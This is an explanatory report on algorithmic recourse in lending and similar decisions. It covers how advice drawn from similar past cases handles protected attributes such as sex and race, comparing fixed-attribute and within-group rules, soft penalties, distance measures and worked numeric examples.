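# Protected attributes as hard constraints when recommendations are drawn from similar past cases

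## Advice drawn from similar past cases

When a bank refuses someone a loan, she may ask what she would have to change to get one. Some computer systems find an answer by searching the bank's records for similar applicants whom the bank approved. They then turn the differences between her and those applicants into advice, such as paying off a credit card or saving for another year. Employers and benefits offices that decide by formula can advise the people they refuse in the same way.

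The people the search finds may also differ from the applicant in sex or race. She cannot act on that difference, and discrimination law limits how anyone may use it. Many designers therefore treat such attributes as a hard constraint, which no gain in similarity can outweigh.

Computer scientists study this kind of advice as algorithmic recourse. In this report, *recourse* means the changes a person can make to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, though the literature uses the word more loosely. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) defines it as the ability to get the desired outcome from a fixed model, while others use it for the set of changes itself. *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022) compares the competing definitions and separates two questions a loan applicant may have: which profile would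 have got the loan, and which actions would have brought her to that profile. A search through old records can answer only the first.

A *profile* lists the facts about a person that a decision depends on, such as income, debts and years in a job. Each fact is a *feature*. A *past case* is a stored record of an earlier person's features and the decision that person received.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that organisations explain automated decisions with *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change that would have led to a different result. For example, an applicant might be told that they were refused a loan because of their income, and that they would have got it with a specified higher income and everything else the same. People can use such an explanation without understanding how the model works.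 The explanations were meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, and only the last of these is recourse. Telling a woman that she would have got the loan had she been a man can be a correct counterfactual explanation, but it is useless as recourse.

### Why recourse matters

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, start from planning. A person applies for a loan to buy a car, wants the car in order to reach a well-paid job, and wants the job in order to look after a family. A refusal disrupts every plan that depended on the loan. She can rebuild the plan only if she knows what would change the decision, because she can plan for a goal, rather than just hope for it, only when she can choose a means to it. They call the capacity to act on long plans temporally extended agency. It depends on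 trust, because it makes little sense to take a training course if the certificate might be withheld for unforeseeable reasons.

One account of recourse draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a modally robust good, which delivers some benefit across many ways things might have gone. Friendship is an example, because a friend favours you now and would go on favouring you if your luck turned. On this account, people have reason to want a similarly lasting ability to put things right, which is more than the reversal of one bad decision, just as friendship is more than one favour. Pettit's framework is consequentialist, so the account also offers a Kantian argument that dignity lies in choosing one's own ends and directing one's own life, and that recourse protects both.

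They also distinguish recourse in the narrow sense from appeal. If the bank's file wrongly records a default, the applicant needs the bank to correct the file and does not need to change anything herself.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano raise an objection to their own argument. Advice about what to change puts the work on the person who has just been refused, and disadvantaged people probably need recourse most often while having the least time, money and energy for it. They reply that the well-off already have recourse, through lawyers who get parking tickets expunged and friends who find them jobs, and that distributing it more fairly does not prevent anyone from addressing the underlying insecurity. This seems right, but only for advice that a person can follow. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) argues that changes people cannot carry out give them no meaningful agency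 and may misrepresent a structural obstacle as a personal failing. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would set a limit on the burden, above which the system warns that the change is probably too onerous to be worth pursuing.

Advice can also become outdated. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studied settings where people compete for limited resources. If many of them follow their recommendations, the acceptance threshold can move, and someone who did everything asked may still be rejected. As one remedy, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest giving advice an expiry date and having the institution honour it until then, even if the rules have changed for everyone else.

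### The closest profile that the decision rule accepts

Most methods turn the applicant's question into an optimisation problem. Write x for her profile and h for the decision rule, the function (often a machine-learning model) that returns 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Write d(x, x′) for the distance between her profile and some other profile x′. The basic problem is then:

minimise d(x, x′) over all profiles x′, subject to h(x′) = 1.

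Of all the profiles that would get the loan, x′ is the one most like hers, x. The suggested changes are the features in which x′ differs from x.

The distance is a *similarity measure* turned upside down, small when two people are alike. Somebody has to choose it, and the choice settles who counts as similar. Wachter and colleagues took the absolute difference in each feature, divided it by the amount that feature typically varies from person to person, and added up the results:

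d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here k runs over the features, and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance of people's values from the feature's median. If the differences weren't divided by MADₖ, a feature with a wide range, such as income in dollars, would outweigh features with narrow ranges. Summing absolute differences also tends to give answers that change only a few features, which makes them easier to explain. The method solves the problem by adding a penalty for any gap between the model's score for x′ and the score the person needs, and raising the penalty's weight until the gap is small enough.

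Distance is a poor guide to effort, though. It is usually the same in both directions, while effort is not: Karimi and colleagues note that spending money is easier than saving it. Hence a separate quantity, *recourse cost*, a number for the size or difficulty of the recommended change. Ustun and colleagues put cost in the place of distance and search over actions:

minimise cost(a; x) over actions a in A(x), subject to h(x + a) = 1.

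The method covers linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The set A(x) holds only the actions open to this person, so the method never advises anyone to become younger or give up a doctorate. Its ready-made cost functions measure changes in percentiles, roughly the share of the population the person would have to overtake. The method searches A(x) for the change that flips the decision with the lowest value of the cost function. If no such change exists, this proves that the model gives the person no recourse within A(x).

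Both formulations allow one of the applicant's features to change while the others stay fixed. In practice, a new job may change her income, hours and address together. Karimi and colleagues argue that sound recommendations require a causal model of how the features affect one another, and they cite a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without full knowledge of those relations. They concede that researchers often solve the distance problem anyway because it requires fewer assumptions.

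### Stored people and constructed profiles

In the basic problem, x′ need not match anyone who ever applied, and a computer may assemble it value by value. The alternative is to search only the past cases and take the closest one with the opposite decision. Researchers in case-based reasoning, the branch of AI that solves new problems by consulting old ones, call that record the *nearest unlike neighbour*. The idea predates the interest in recourse. A survey, *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), lists a 1995 paper by B. V. Dasarathy that presented the nearest unlike neighbour as an aid to judging how much confidence a decision deserves.

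*GLANCE* (2024) describes a simple version of the search, in which the system stores the profile of every person who was treated favourably. When a refused person asks for advice, the system returns the few stored profiles that are closest to theirs.

Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, argued that a stored case is inherently plausible because it comes from actual experience, whereas constructed profiles can call for absurd changes, such as an enormous rise in salary. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) adopts the nearest unlike neighbour for much the same reason. A past case does show that a certain combination of features can occur in one life, but not that this applicant could reach it from her current circumstances. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a Middle Eastern doctoral student to whom the United States denies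 a visa. Similar students from other countries may well get one, so the comparison is realistic, but the student cannot change their birthplace.

Close matches can also be scarce. Keane and Smyth counted the feature differences between cases with opposite outcomes in twenty standard datasets. They argued that people understand an explanation best when it changes only one or two features, but in nearly every dataset fewer than 1% of pairs were that close. Most pairs differed in more than five features. The test is strict because it covers all pairs, not just the nearest, and counts two almost equal incomes as different. Allowing a small tolerance produced only slightly more close pairs.

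An applicant with few similar past cases may still have many options. Ustun and colleagues object to methods that treat a change as feasible only if the data contain an example of it, because there may be a way to get approved that no earlier applicant took.

Many methods therefore build their advice from a stored case. A variant in *GLANCE* tests points on a line between the refused person and an approved neighbour, looking for one that the model accepts and that requires less change. In *NICE*, Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021) find the nearest unlike neighbour, considering only past cases where the model's prediction matches the recorded outcome, and copy its values into the applicant's profile step by step until the decision flips. A user can prioritise few changes, a short distance or a realistic result, but in their tests on forty datasets, prioritising realism led to more changes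 and longer distances. Keane and Smyth look for stored pairs that differ in only a feature or two and use the same kind of difference to build advice for the new person. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) replaces the individual record with a probability model of favourable outcomes.

When a method starts from a neighbour, the choice of neighbour affects the advice even if the finished profile matches nobody. A woman may receive a recommendation that keeps her sex unchanged but takes all its target values from a man.

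### When the closest match is of another sex or race

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that discrimination law restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. A *proxy* is an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected attribute, as a first name often does about sex. In US law, *disparate treatment* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means applying a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification.

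The legal status of disparate impact in US lending is disputed. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation on credit discrimination, issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the notice on CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations challenged the rule in federal court on October 29.

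A search without constraints treats sex like any other feature. A difference in sex adds one term to the distance, so an approved man whose income, debts and work history nearly match a woman's can be closer to her than any approved woman. Keane and Smyth give an example of a bad match from an imaginary app for drivers, which compares a man over the alcohol limit with a woman under it who had also eaten, drunk slightly more and spread her drinking over a longer time. They call the match bad because it differs in four features. By that count alone, a woman who differed from the man only in sex and in having eaten would be a good match. They treat impossible changes as a separate problem, and note that many researchers simply "lock" features such as gender.

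The decision rule can add to the difficulty. If it gives weight to race, changing a person's race is a small change that leads to a different decision, and a search for small changes will tend to find it. Wachter and colleagues saw this when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, using data known to produce models biased against Black students. They then looked for the closest profile to each student's that would get an average prediction. In their final version, the closest profiles for the white students differed only in exam score. For the Black students in their examples, the closest profiles had a higher exam score and were white. This result is valuable as a diagnosis because it reveals that the prediction depends on race, but no student could use it as advice.

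Deleting the protected attribute from the records does not stop the search from matching people across groups. It only hides those matches, and proxies for the attribute remain. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention a hiring tool that favoured applicants named Jared. A search for ways to satisfy such a tool could recommend a change of name, which is possible but which no employer should ask for.

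The argument from planning implies that advice should not call for a change in a protected attribute such as sex, because a woman cannot choose that change as a means to her goal, so the advice gives her no plan. This matches common practice. For example, *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing recourse methods, holds sex fixed in its tasks on income, reoffending and credit.

The argument from planning does little to settle whether advice to a woman may draw on men's records. A man's record may supply a savings target that the bank would also accept from her, or the target may have been enough for him only because he was a man. A fixed-attribute rule excludes recommending a change of sex, while a within-group rule excludes the men's records, and the same woman can get different advice under each.

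## Protected, immutable and actionable features

Before applying either rule, a designer must decide which features it covers. The simplest approach is to keep one list, assuming that people cannot change their protected attributes and can act on everything else. Current methods often come close to this. *ElliCE* (2026), for example, classes both demographic characteristics and historical records as immutable. It has a separate class for features that can change only within a range, such as level of education, which cannot fall.

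Protected, immutable and actionable features need separate lists because the three properties have different sources. Whether an attribute is *protected* depends on the law, which can vary with the place and the kind of decision. A feature is *immutable* if the system assumes that the person cannot change it. A feature is *actionable* if the person can deliberately change it and an institution may properly ask them to.

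Ustun and colleagues define immutability formally. A(x) is the set of actions open to a person, and Aⱼ(x) is the set of changes allowed in feature j. The feature is immutable if Aⱼ(x) = {0}, meaning that it cannot change. It is conditionally immutable if this holds only for some people, such as those who already have a doctorate. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* adds a set of features that may change only in a prescribed direction. This notation does not show why a feature is fixed, which matters when a designer is classifying an unclear case.

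### Eight attributes compared

The table applies the definitions to eight attributes. Its second column describes the United States.

| Attribute | Protected? | Can it change? | Reason to fix it in advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | No | The person cannot change it |
| Sex | Yes | Not for most people, though some transition | Most people cannot change it, and an institution should not ask anyone to |
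| Age | Yes, but federal employment law covers only people aged 40 and over | It rises on its own and never falls | The person can only wait |
| Marital status | In lending, and in employment under some state laws | Yes | An institution should not ask |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | An institution should not ask |
| Disability | In employment and housing, but the federal credit law does not list it | Sometimes, with treatment or time | Many people cannot change it, and an institution should not ask anyone to |
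| Pregnancy | In employment, as part of sex discrimination | Yes | An institution should not ask |
| Height | Only in a few places, such as Michigan | Hardly at all in adults | The person cannot change it |

Only race fits neatly on a single list of protected and immutable features. Height is fixed but mostly unprotected, although it can act as a proxy for sex. A past loan default also cannot be undone, and no law protects defaulters as a group. When Ustun and colleagues audited a model of credit card default, they traced some people's lack of recourse to a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. The proposed remedy was to record only recent defaults, so that the feature could change with time.

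Age is harder to classify because it changes without any action. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, treated it as actionable, but only upward. In a test on German credit data, their model classed a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 as a risky customer. A standard search found that he would pass at 38 if nothing else changed, which amounts to telling him to wait six years. Their causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which scored 42% lower on their cost function. That figure depends on how the function weights a year of waiting. It divided each change by the feature's range, so a year counted as a small fraction of the gap between the youngest and oldest customers.

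Holding age constant causes a different problem. An applicant who saves for two years will be two years older when she reapplies, so a system that keeps her age fixed checks a profile she will never have. It seems better to let age rise with the time the other changes take, and never to recommend ageing for its own sake.

The same paper by Karimi and colleagues has a category for features that can change but that nobody can set directly, such as a credit score, which may rise after someone increases their savings. Nothing the person does may change an immutable feature, even indirectly, so the system must also hold constant whatever causes that feature in its causal model. In the paper's example, holding race constant means holding birthplace constant too.

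### Cannot, should not be asked to, does not want to

The claim that someone *cannot* change a feature is factual, and evidence can settle it. People cannot change their race or height, or become younger. They also cannot reduce their number of past pregnancies, a feature in some medical datasets.

Saying that an institution *should not ask* for a change is a judgement about its proper role. Ustun and colleagues give being married as an example of a feature that "should not be considered actionable", and they list it separately from the immutable ones. People do marry, divorce and convert, but it is not a lender's role to ask them to. Advice from a bank is hard to dismiss for someone who needs its money, even though applicants can ignore it and someone who already plans to marry might like to know that it would help. If marriage would turn the refusal into an approval, the decision rule also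 treats unmarried people worse. The bank should examine that rule, because the applicant's marriage would not change it.

A person who *does not want to* change a feature has a preference, and preferences differ between people. None of the eight attributes needs to be held fixed for everyone on this ground. It applies more naturally to ordinary features such as occupation, since only some applicants would be willing to retrain. Holding occupation fixed for everyone because many people dislike changing jobs would deprive those applicants of a useful option. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* accordingly treats preferences as soft constraints and reserves hard constraints for features that a person is unable to act on.

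For the doubtful attributes, a designer has to decide what the recorded value means and what the institution could openly demand. Some people change their recorded sex, so a rule that excluded only impossible changes could still let the system advise them to change it. The rule must also exclude changes that the institution could not properly request. Disability needs the same judgement. Treatment may change the recorded value for some applicants, but an employer who recommends treatment is asking the person to change when changing the workplace might be enough. Advice to reapply after a pregnancy ends may look like a request to wait, but it makes the pregnancy a reason for refusal.

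Some search methods, such as FACE, leave these restrictions to the user. Ustun and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of a restriction by running the audit with the feature fixed and again with it free, then comparing how many people have recourse. This helps with a feature such as occupation, where the designer is weighing usefulness against burden, but it should not decide whether religion is fixed. If many people lose their only option when religion is fixed, the decision rule depends too heavily on religion.

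### Marriage as a recommendation

Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, treated marital status as changeable. Their method, FACTS, audits a decision rule by looking for groups in which people of one sex or race would find it harder to get a better result. They tested it on the Adult dataset, US census records that researchers use to predict whether someone has a high income. The favourable decision was a statistical model's prediction of high income, and the test involved no applications.

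The audit covered 10,205 people for whom the model predicted a low income. An algorithm searched for combinations of features, such as an age band with an occupation, that each described at least 1% of the women and at least 1% of the men. It found 12,880 such subgroups. FACTS took its candidate changes from combinations that were common among people with a high-income prediction. It then calculated the *effectiveness* of each change a in each group G, which is the share of the group whose prediction the change would flip:

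eff(a, G) = (number of people x in G for whom h(a(x)) = 1) / (number of people in G)

Here a(x) is the person's profile after the change. One of the fairness metrics measured how much effort each sex would need to reach an effectiveness of 70%.

On this measure, one of the subgroups with the worst score was white people aged 41 to 50 who had never married and whose household status was "not in family". For the women, FACTS proposed changing marital status to married and household status to match, with an effectiveness of 70.49%. For the men, it printed "No recourses for this subgroup" and reported an infinite unfairness score against them.

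The message for the men means that no single change reached the 70% threshold, which the women's result only just passed. On a measure that compared effectiveness directly, the gap between the sexes was 11 percentage points, which puts the men's figure at about 59% or more. With the threshold at 30%, the audit rated the same subgroup as fair. The model did respond differently to marriage for women and men, but the contrast between a 70% success rate and none comes from the threshold.

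The design also explains why marriage came up. FACTS could change only the features in a subgroup's description, which here were age, race, marital status and household status. It therefore could not suggest a new occupation or longer hours for this subgroup, although the same women also belonged to other subgroups whose descriptions may have allowed those changes. The feasibility rules prevented age and education from falling and ruled out changes to unknown values. Marital status had only a soft penalty, a difficulty weight of 5, compared with 4 for occupation and 10 for age. Native country also had a weight of 4, although people cannot change where they were born.

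The changes also involved age and religion. In an audit by race, some proposed changes combined marriage with a move into an older age band. On an advertising dataset, FACTS tested a change of religion to Christianity for one subgroup, which flipped the prediction for 9.86% of the women and none of the men.

Letting marital status vary helps diagnose the model, as letting race vary did in the test by Wachter and colleagues. Here it reveals that the model associates marriage with high income and that the association affects women and men differently. The result is improper as advice. It is also useless, because changing the entry for marital status flips a prediction, and the test does not show that marrying would raise a woman's income. Kavouras and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which changes are "ethical" to suggest is complicated, and they describe their weights as only indicative.

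The marriage recommendation was possible only because marital status was allowed to change. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) used the same census data but allowed changes only in years of education and weekly working hours. This prevented the search from recommending marriage, but also from revealing that the model relied on marital status. A designer who wants to prevent such recommendations and still detect that reliance can keep two lists of changeable features, one for audits that includes marital status and one for advice to people that excludes it.

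### Labels that vary by dataset

In recent research, these labels still depend on what each dataset contains. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that make predictions from a few labelled examples supplied with each request, without separate training on the task. Before testing each candidate profile, its search method restores immutable features to their original values and reverses any forbidden movement. This correction is only as good as the feature labels, which the researchers chose separately for five datasets.

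- **Student Performance:** They fixed gender, age and ethnicity, and allowed parental education only to rise.
- **Diabetes:** They fixed age and the number of pregnancies.
- **COMPAS**, a dataset on reoffending: They fixed sex and used a version without the race column. They set no limits on the direction of other changes.
- **Corporate Rating:** They left every feature changeable, since the records describe companies.
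- **Australian Credit:** They left every feature changeable because the names are anonymised.

Some of these labels are doubtful even where the feature names are clear. Parents can gain qualifications, but a student cannot do it for them, so parental education can change without being actionable for the student. The diabetes data include a score based on family history, which the researchers did not hold fixed. In their worked example, one comparison method raised that score from 0.627 to 0.672, and the results table still marked the advice as actionable. Patients cannot change their relatives' medical history, which US law also protects as genetic information in employment. The table did flag a more obvious error by DiCE, an established method, which advised a 50-year-old with six pregnancies to become 35 and reduce the number of pregnancies to three.

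In the Australian Credit data, a designer cannot tell from the codes alone which features are protected. Each applicant has fourteen personal and financial features, six categorical and eight numerical, named only A1 to A14. A column with two codes could record sex, marital status or telephone ownership. Advice to change A1 from 0 to 1 would look like any other small change, even if A1 recorded sex. The designer could not apply a fixed-attribute rule or a within-group rule, because both require knowing which column holds the protected attribute.

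With one of the models, Dong and colleagues found a profile with the desired prediction for every refused applicant in the Australian data, at a lower average cost than two of the three established methods they compared. This shows that the search works on the model, but not that the applicants could have followed the advice. Because the columns are anonymised, an unknown share of the changes may involve features that nobody can alter or that no lender should mention. Fixing all fourteen columns would leave no advice to give. The organisation that anonymised the data could solve the problem by marking the protected and immutable columns, without revealing what the others contain.

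## Fixing an attribute and matching only within a group

A designer who knows which column holds the protected attribute can constrain the profile the system recommends or the past cases it consults. Under the *fixed-attribute rule*, the recommended profile must keep the person's own value of the attribute. Under the *within-group rule*, only past cases with the person's own value may inform the advice. The two rules are easy to confuse because they have the same effect in the simplest kind of search.

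### The two rules as conditions

Write a person's profile as x = (s, z), where s is the protected attribute and z is everything else. Past case i is (sᵢ, zᵢ), and the system recommends x′ = (s′, z′). The rules are then:

fixed-attribute rule: s′ = s

within-group rule: past case i may affect x′ only if sᵢ = s

*Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* states the first condition for every immutable feature. The second appears in *Private Counterfactual Retrieval With Immutable Features* (Meel, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024), which is about how a refused applicant could find the closest accepted record without revealing her data to the bank. The applicant chooses which features must stay the same. Let Θ be the set of accepted records that agree with her on those features. She looks for the record yᵢ in Θ with the smallest distance d(x, yᵢ) from her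 own record x.

A designer can check the within-group rule for a woman by deleting every man's record and running the search again. Her advice should stay exactly the same. Many distances divide each feature by its range or typical variation. If the designer calculated those figures from everyone's records, removing the men changes the scale and may change which woman is nearest. To pass the test, the designer has to calculate the scale from women's records alone. The rule covers only the search for advice, so it does not matter here that the bank trained its decision rule on both sexes.

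### When the rules coincide

If the system returns a stored case unaltered, then s′ = sᵢ, so the rules s′ = s and sᵢ = s allow the same cases. Meel and colleagues study an applicant in this position. She has no access to the bank's model and cannot test a profile of her own, so she can only choose among the accepted records.

The two rules can give different results when the system is allowed to edit the past case. The simplest version of NICE, the method by Brughmans and colleagues, returns the nearest unlike neighbour unchanged, while the other versions copy some of its values into the person's own case and test the result. If a woman's recommendation combines a man's financial values with her own sex, it satisfies the fixed-attribute rule but breaks the within-group rule.

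A method that matches only within a group can recommend changing the protected attribute only if it does more than copy values from past cases. For example, it might start from a woman's record, search freely from there, and end by recommending a change of sex. A method that only copies values from women's records cannot do this, because those records all have the same value for sex. For copying methods, the within-group rule is therefore stricter than fixing the attribute.

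Marking a feature as immutable can therefore mean different things within the same software. When *ElliCE* searches stored records, it first removes candidates that break the immutability constraints, which amounts to matching only within a group. When it constructs a new profile, it only keeps the immutable features from changing, which amounts to fixing the attribute. *ElliCE*'s example from the German Credit data fixes a column called "Personal status & Sex", and a filter on that column would match people on marital status as well as sex.

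Past cases can also inform advice without supplying any of its values. In *counterfactuals*, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) present a software package that includes MOC, which evolves a population of candidate profiles. The user can list features that MOC must not change. But MOC can take its starting population from stored records, and it measures how realistic a candidate is by its distance from the nearest records. Fixing sex in the recommended profile does not by itself exclude the other sex's records from either step.

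### Four past cases

A bank refuses a loan to a woman with an income of 30 and savings of 4, both in thousands of dollars. Its records contain four approved applicants. The distance between two applicants is the sum of the absolute differences in their income and savings, leaving sex out for now. This distance is also the recourse cost.

| Approved applicant | Income | Savings | Distance from the woman | Income plus savings |
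|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 34 | 5 | 5 | 39 |
| Second man | 38 | 4 | 8 | 42 |
| First woman | 42 | 6 | 14 | 48 |
| Second woman | 40 | 12 | 18 | 52 |

Suppose first that the bank approves everyone whose income and savings add up to at least 38. The applicant's total is 34. Without constraints, the search returns the first man. This is a *cross-group match*, which pairs a person with a past case from another protected group. A system that follows the fixed-attribute rule can keep her sex unchanged, copy his income and savings, and test the result. The total is 39, so the bank would approve her, at a cost of 5. The within-group rule excludes both men, and the nearest remaining case is the first woman, at a cost of 14. The system therefore tells the applicant that she needs 12 more in income and 2 more in savings, although 4 and 1 would have been enough.

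Part of that difference comes from copying the whole case. The applicant is 4 short, so the smallest successful change has a cost of 4. If the system copies the first woman's income and leaves the applicant's savings alone, the cost falls from 14 to 12. It could also move her figures gradually towards the first woman's and stop at the first point that the bank would accept, much as the variant in *GLANCE* does. She would then have to go only two-sevenths of the way, at a cost of 4, and moving towards the first man in the same way would also cost 4. In this example, the within-group rule raises the cost only when the system copies figures without testing smaller changes. If the bank gave income and savings different weights, the choice of neighbour would affect the cost even with such tests.

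Now suppose the bank requires a total of 46 from women and 38 from men. It would still have approved the same four people and refused the applicant. With the first man's figures she would now be refused, because 39 is less than 46, and the second man's figures would fail too. With the first woman's figures, which total 48, she would be approved. The within-group rule gives the same advice as before, but this time she needs most of the recommended change, because the smallest change that would succeed is 12. The advice is valid, but it passes on a discriminatory threshold. She learns what has worked for a woman, but not that a man could get the loan with a total 8 lower.

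Under the fixed-attribute rule, the outcome depends on whether the system tests each past case's figures with her own sex entered. If it does, it will reject both men's figures and arrive at the first woman's, as the within-group rule does. If it copies the first man's figures without testing them, it gives her a plan that ends in another refusal.

The second threshold also removes NICE's usual guarantee of finding an answer, which holds because the last mixture it can build is the neighbour's own profile, which the model accepts. With the first man as the neighbour, every mixture that the bank would accept has her sex changed to male. The smallest change gives a man with an income of 34 and savings of 4. If the designer fixes the sex column, the bank would accept none of the mixtures, and the method has to try another neighbour or report that it found nothing.

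The four records would be the same under either threshold, so they don't show which one the bank applies to women. A system can find out by testing if it can query the decision rule. Otherwise, it must risk one of two errors. Copying the first man's figures saves her 9 if the bank treats everyone alike, but gives her a useless plan if it does not. The within-group rule avoids the useless plan, but requires 9 more than necessary if the bank treats everyone alike. A record of a refused woman with a total between 38 and 46 would show that the bank applies the higher threshold to women, but a search that stores only approvals does not contain one. Whether a lender may lawfully choose the evidence by sex is a separate question.

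### How large a penalty has to be

Instead of excluding the men, a designer can let the search consider them and charge for the mismatch. The distance becomes:

D(x, xᵢ) = income difference + savings difference + λ · [sᵢ ≠ s]

The bracket equals 1 if the sexes differ and 0 if they match, and λ (lambda) is the penalty. The first man is now at 5 + λ and the first woman at 14. The man ranks ahead when λ is below 9, the two tie at 9, and the woman ranks ahead when λ is above 9. This is a *soft penalty*, which a close enough match can outweigh. A hard constraint corresponds to an infinite λ. *From Search to Sampling* (Garg, Nagalapatti and Sarawagi, 2025) defines cost as infinite if two people differ in an immutable attribute such as race, and otherwise as the sum of absolute differences.

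The threshold of 9 is specific to this applicant, since it is the difference between her distances to the nearest woman and the nearest man. A second refused woman with the same income but savings of 7 is 6 away from the first man and 13 away from the first woman, so her threshold is 7. With a penalty of 8, the system would base her advice on the woman's record and the first applicant's on the man's. The same soft penalty can therefore apply the within-group rule to one woman and not to another because of a small difference in their savings.

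A finite penalty can act as a hard constraint if it exceeds the largest total the other features could add up to. Meel and colleagues use such a penalty in one of their schemes. Each of their d features is a whole number from 0 to R, so the squared distance between two people is at most R²d. They multiply the squared difference in every immutable feature by a weight L that is larger than R²d. A case that differs in any immutable feature therefore scores at least L and ranks behind every case that matches on all of them, because those cases score less than L.

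When no past case matches, a filter returns nothing, but a search with a large penalty returns the closest person from another group with no warning. The scheme avoids this by having the applicant check which range the score falls in. Without such a check, the constraint fails for exactly the people whose group has no approved cases.

Penalties can apply to the recommended change as well as to the match. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* multiplies the cost of changing each feature by a weight for how difficult the person finds it:

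costᵤ(A; x) = Σᵢ wᵤ,ᵢ · cost(xᵢ)

Here u is the person, A is the recommended action, and the sum covers the features this person can act on. In the paper's experiments, some recommendations still involved people's least-preferred features despite these weights. Hard constraints exclude such features entirely, but they could make the advice less realistic and less likely to reverse the decision. A soft penalty is inadequate for sex or race because the system could still recommend changing them if the alternatives were penalized heavily enough.

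A system can also learn a penalty from data. In *Follow the Herd*, Madaan and Bedathur (2026) trained a model on simulated histories of people's circumstances over time. They made the penalty for moving from one profile to another proportional to −log p, where p is the model's probability that someone with the first profile would next have the second. A change of race or sex is very unlikely under such a model, so its penalty is very large. In their loan example, the method left both unchanged with no rule requiring it. But the penalty is infinite only if p is exactly zero, and a trained model's estimate may be very small instead. The penalty is therefore strong but still soft, and a designer would need to back it up with an explicit rule.

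### Why many features drown out a mismatch

If the records include sex, an ordinary distance already charges something for a mismatch. The package by Dandl and colleagues uses the Gower distance, which can handle both numbers and categories:

d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σⱼ δⱼ

Here p is the number of features. For a numerical feature, δⱼ is the difference divided by the feature's range. For a categorical feature, δⱼ is 0 if the values match and 1 if they differ. The full German Credit data have 20 features, so a mismatch in one categorical feature adds 1/20, or 0.05, to a distance between 0 and 1.

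The constraint is weak because sex supplies only one of the 20 terms, not because of the division by 20, which shrinks every term equally and leaves the order of the cases unchanged. Before the division, a mismatch in sex adds 1, while the other 19 features together can add as much as 19. If those features were all numerical, differences of only 6% of the range in each would add up to 1.14, enough to outweigh a mismatch in sex. A mismatch in one other category, such as whether the applicant has a registered telephone, also adds 1 and cancels it exactly. The more features a bank records, the more ways the search can rank a man who resembles the applicant in many small respects above a woman who does not.

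Some distances give a mismatch even less weight. The What-If Tool, which Dandl and colleagues also describe, returns the nearest unlike neighbour. It divides numerical differences by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values are spread. It counts a mismatch in a category as the probability that two people in the data share a value. If half the people are women, that probability is 0.5, so a difference in sex counts the same as half a standard deviation of income. With five racial groups of equal size, a difference in race would count as 0.2.

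A designer can turn the Gower distance into a hard constraint by adding a penalty greater than 1 after the averaging, because the distance never exceeds 1. With 20 features, sex would need a weight greater than 19 if the constraint were applied inside the average. *ElliCE* offers optional weights for categories in one of its distances, but such weights enforce the constraint only if someone works out how large they must be. Filtering the records by sex is simpler and needs no such calculation.

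### Deleting the attribute

Deleting the column for sex has the same effect on the search as setting λ to zero. In the four-case example, the nearest case is still the first man, but the records no longer show his sex.

If the sex column is removed, the system cannot recommend a change of sex, so the fixed-attribute rule holds automatically. But the within-group rule becomes impossible to apply, and nobody can check from the remaining records how often a person in one group gets advice based on a case from another.

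In Madaan and Bedathur's synthetic loan data, one refused applicant is a 29-year-old woman who works as a software developer and has $83,000 in the bank. They gave the methods they tested no explicit information about how hard each change would be. FACE, which looks for a path through similar data points, returned a 42-year-old man of another race with $602,000. SCD, which models the distribution of the data, returned a 36-year-old woman of another race with $325,000. Madaan and Bedathur could mark the changes of race and sex as errors because their table included both columns. Without those columns, the result from FACE would have looked like advice to remain a software developer for thirteen years and save about half a million dollars.

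An evaluation may not penalise such errors even if the columns are kept. Madaan and Bedathur's cost formula for these data counts waiting and a change of lifestyle but has no term for race or sex, so the errors visible in the example added nothing to the methods' reported costs.

The effect of deleting the column also depends on whether the bank's decision rule loses it or only the case search does. If only the search loses it, the rule can still require 46 from women and 38 from men, and the search will offer women a man's figures that do not work for them. If the rule loses it too, it cannot set separate thresholds by sex and must give the same decision to any two people whose remaining features are identical. A man's complete set of remaining features would then also work for a woman, but copying only his income and savings may not be enough if the rule gives weight to a proxy such as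 a first name.

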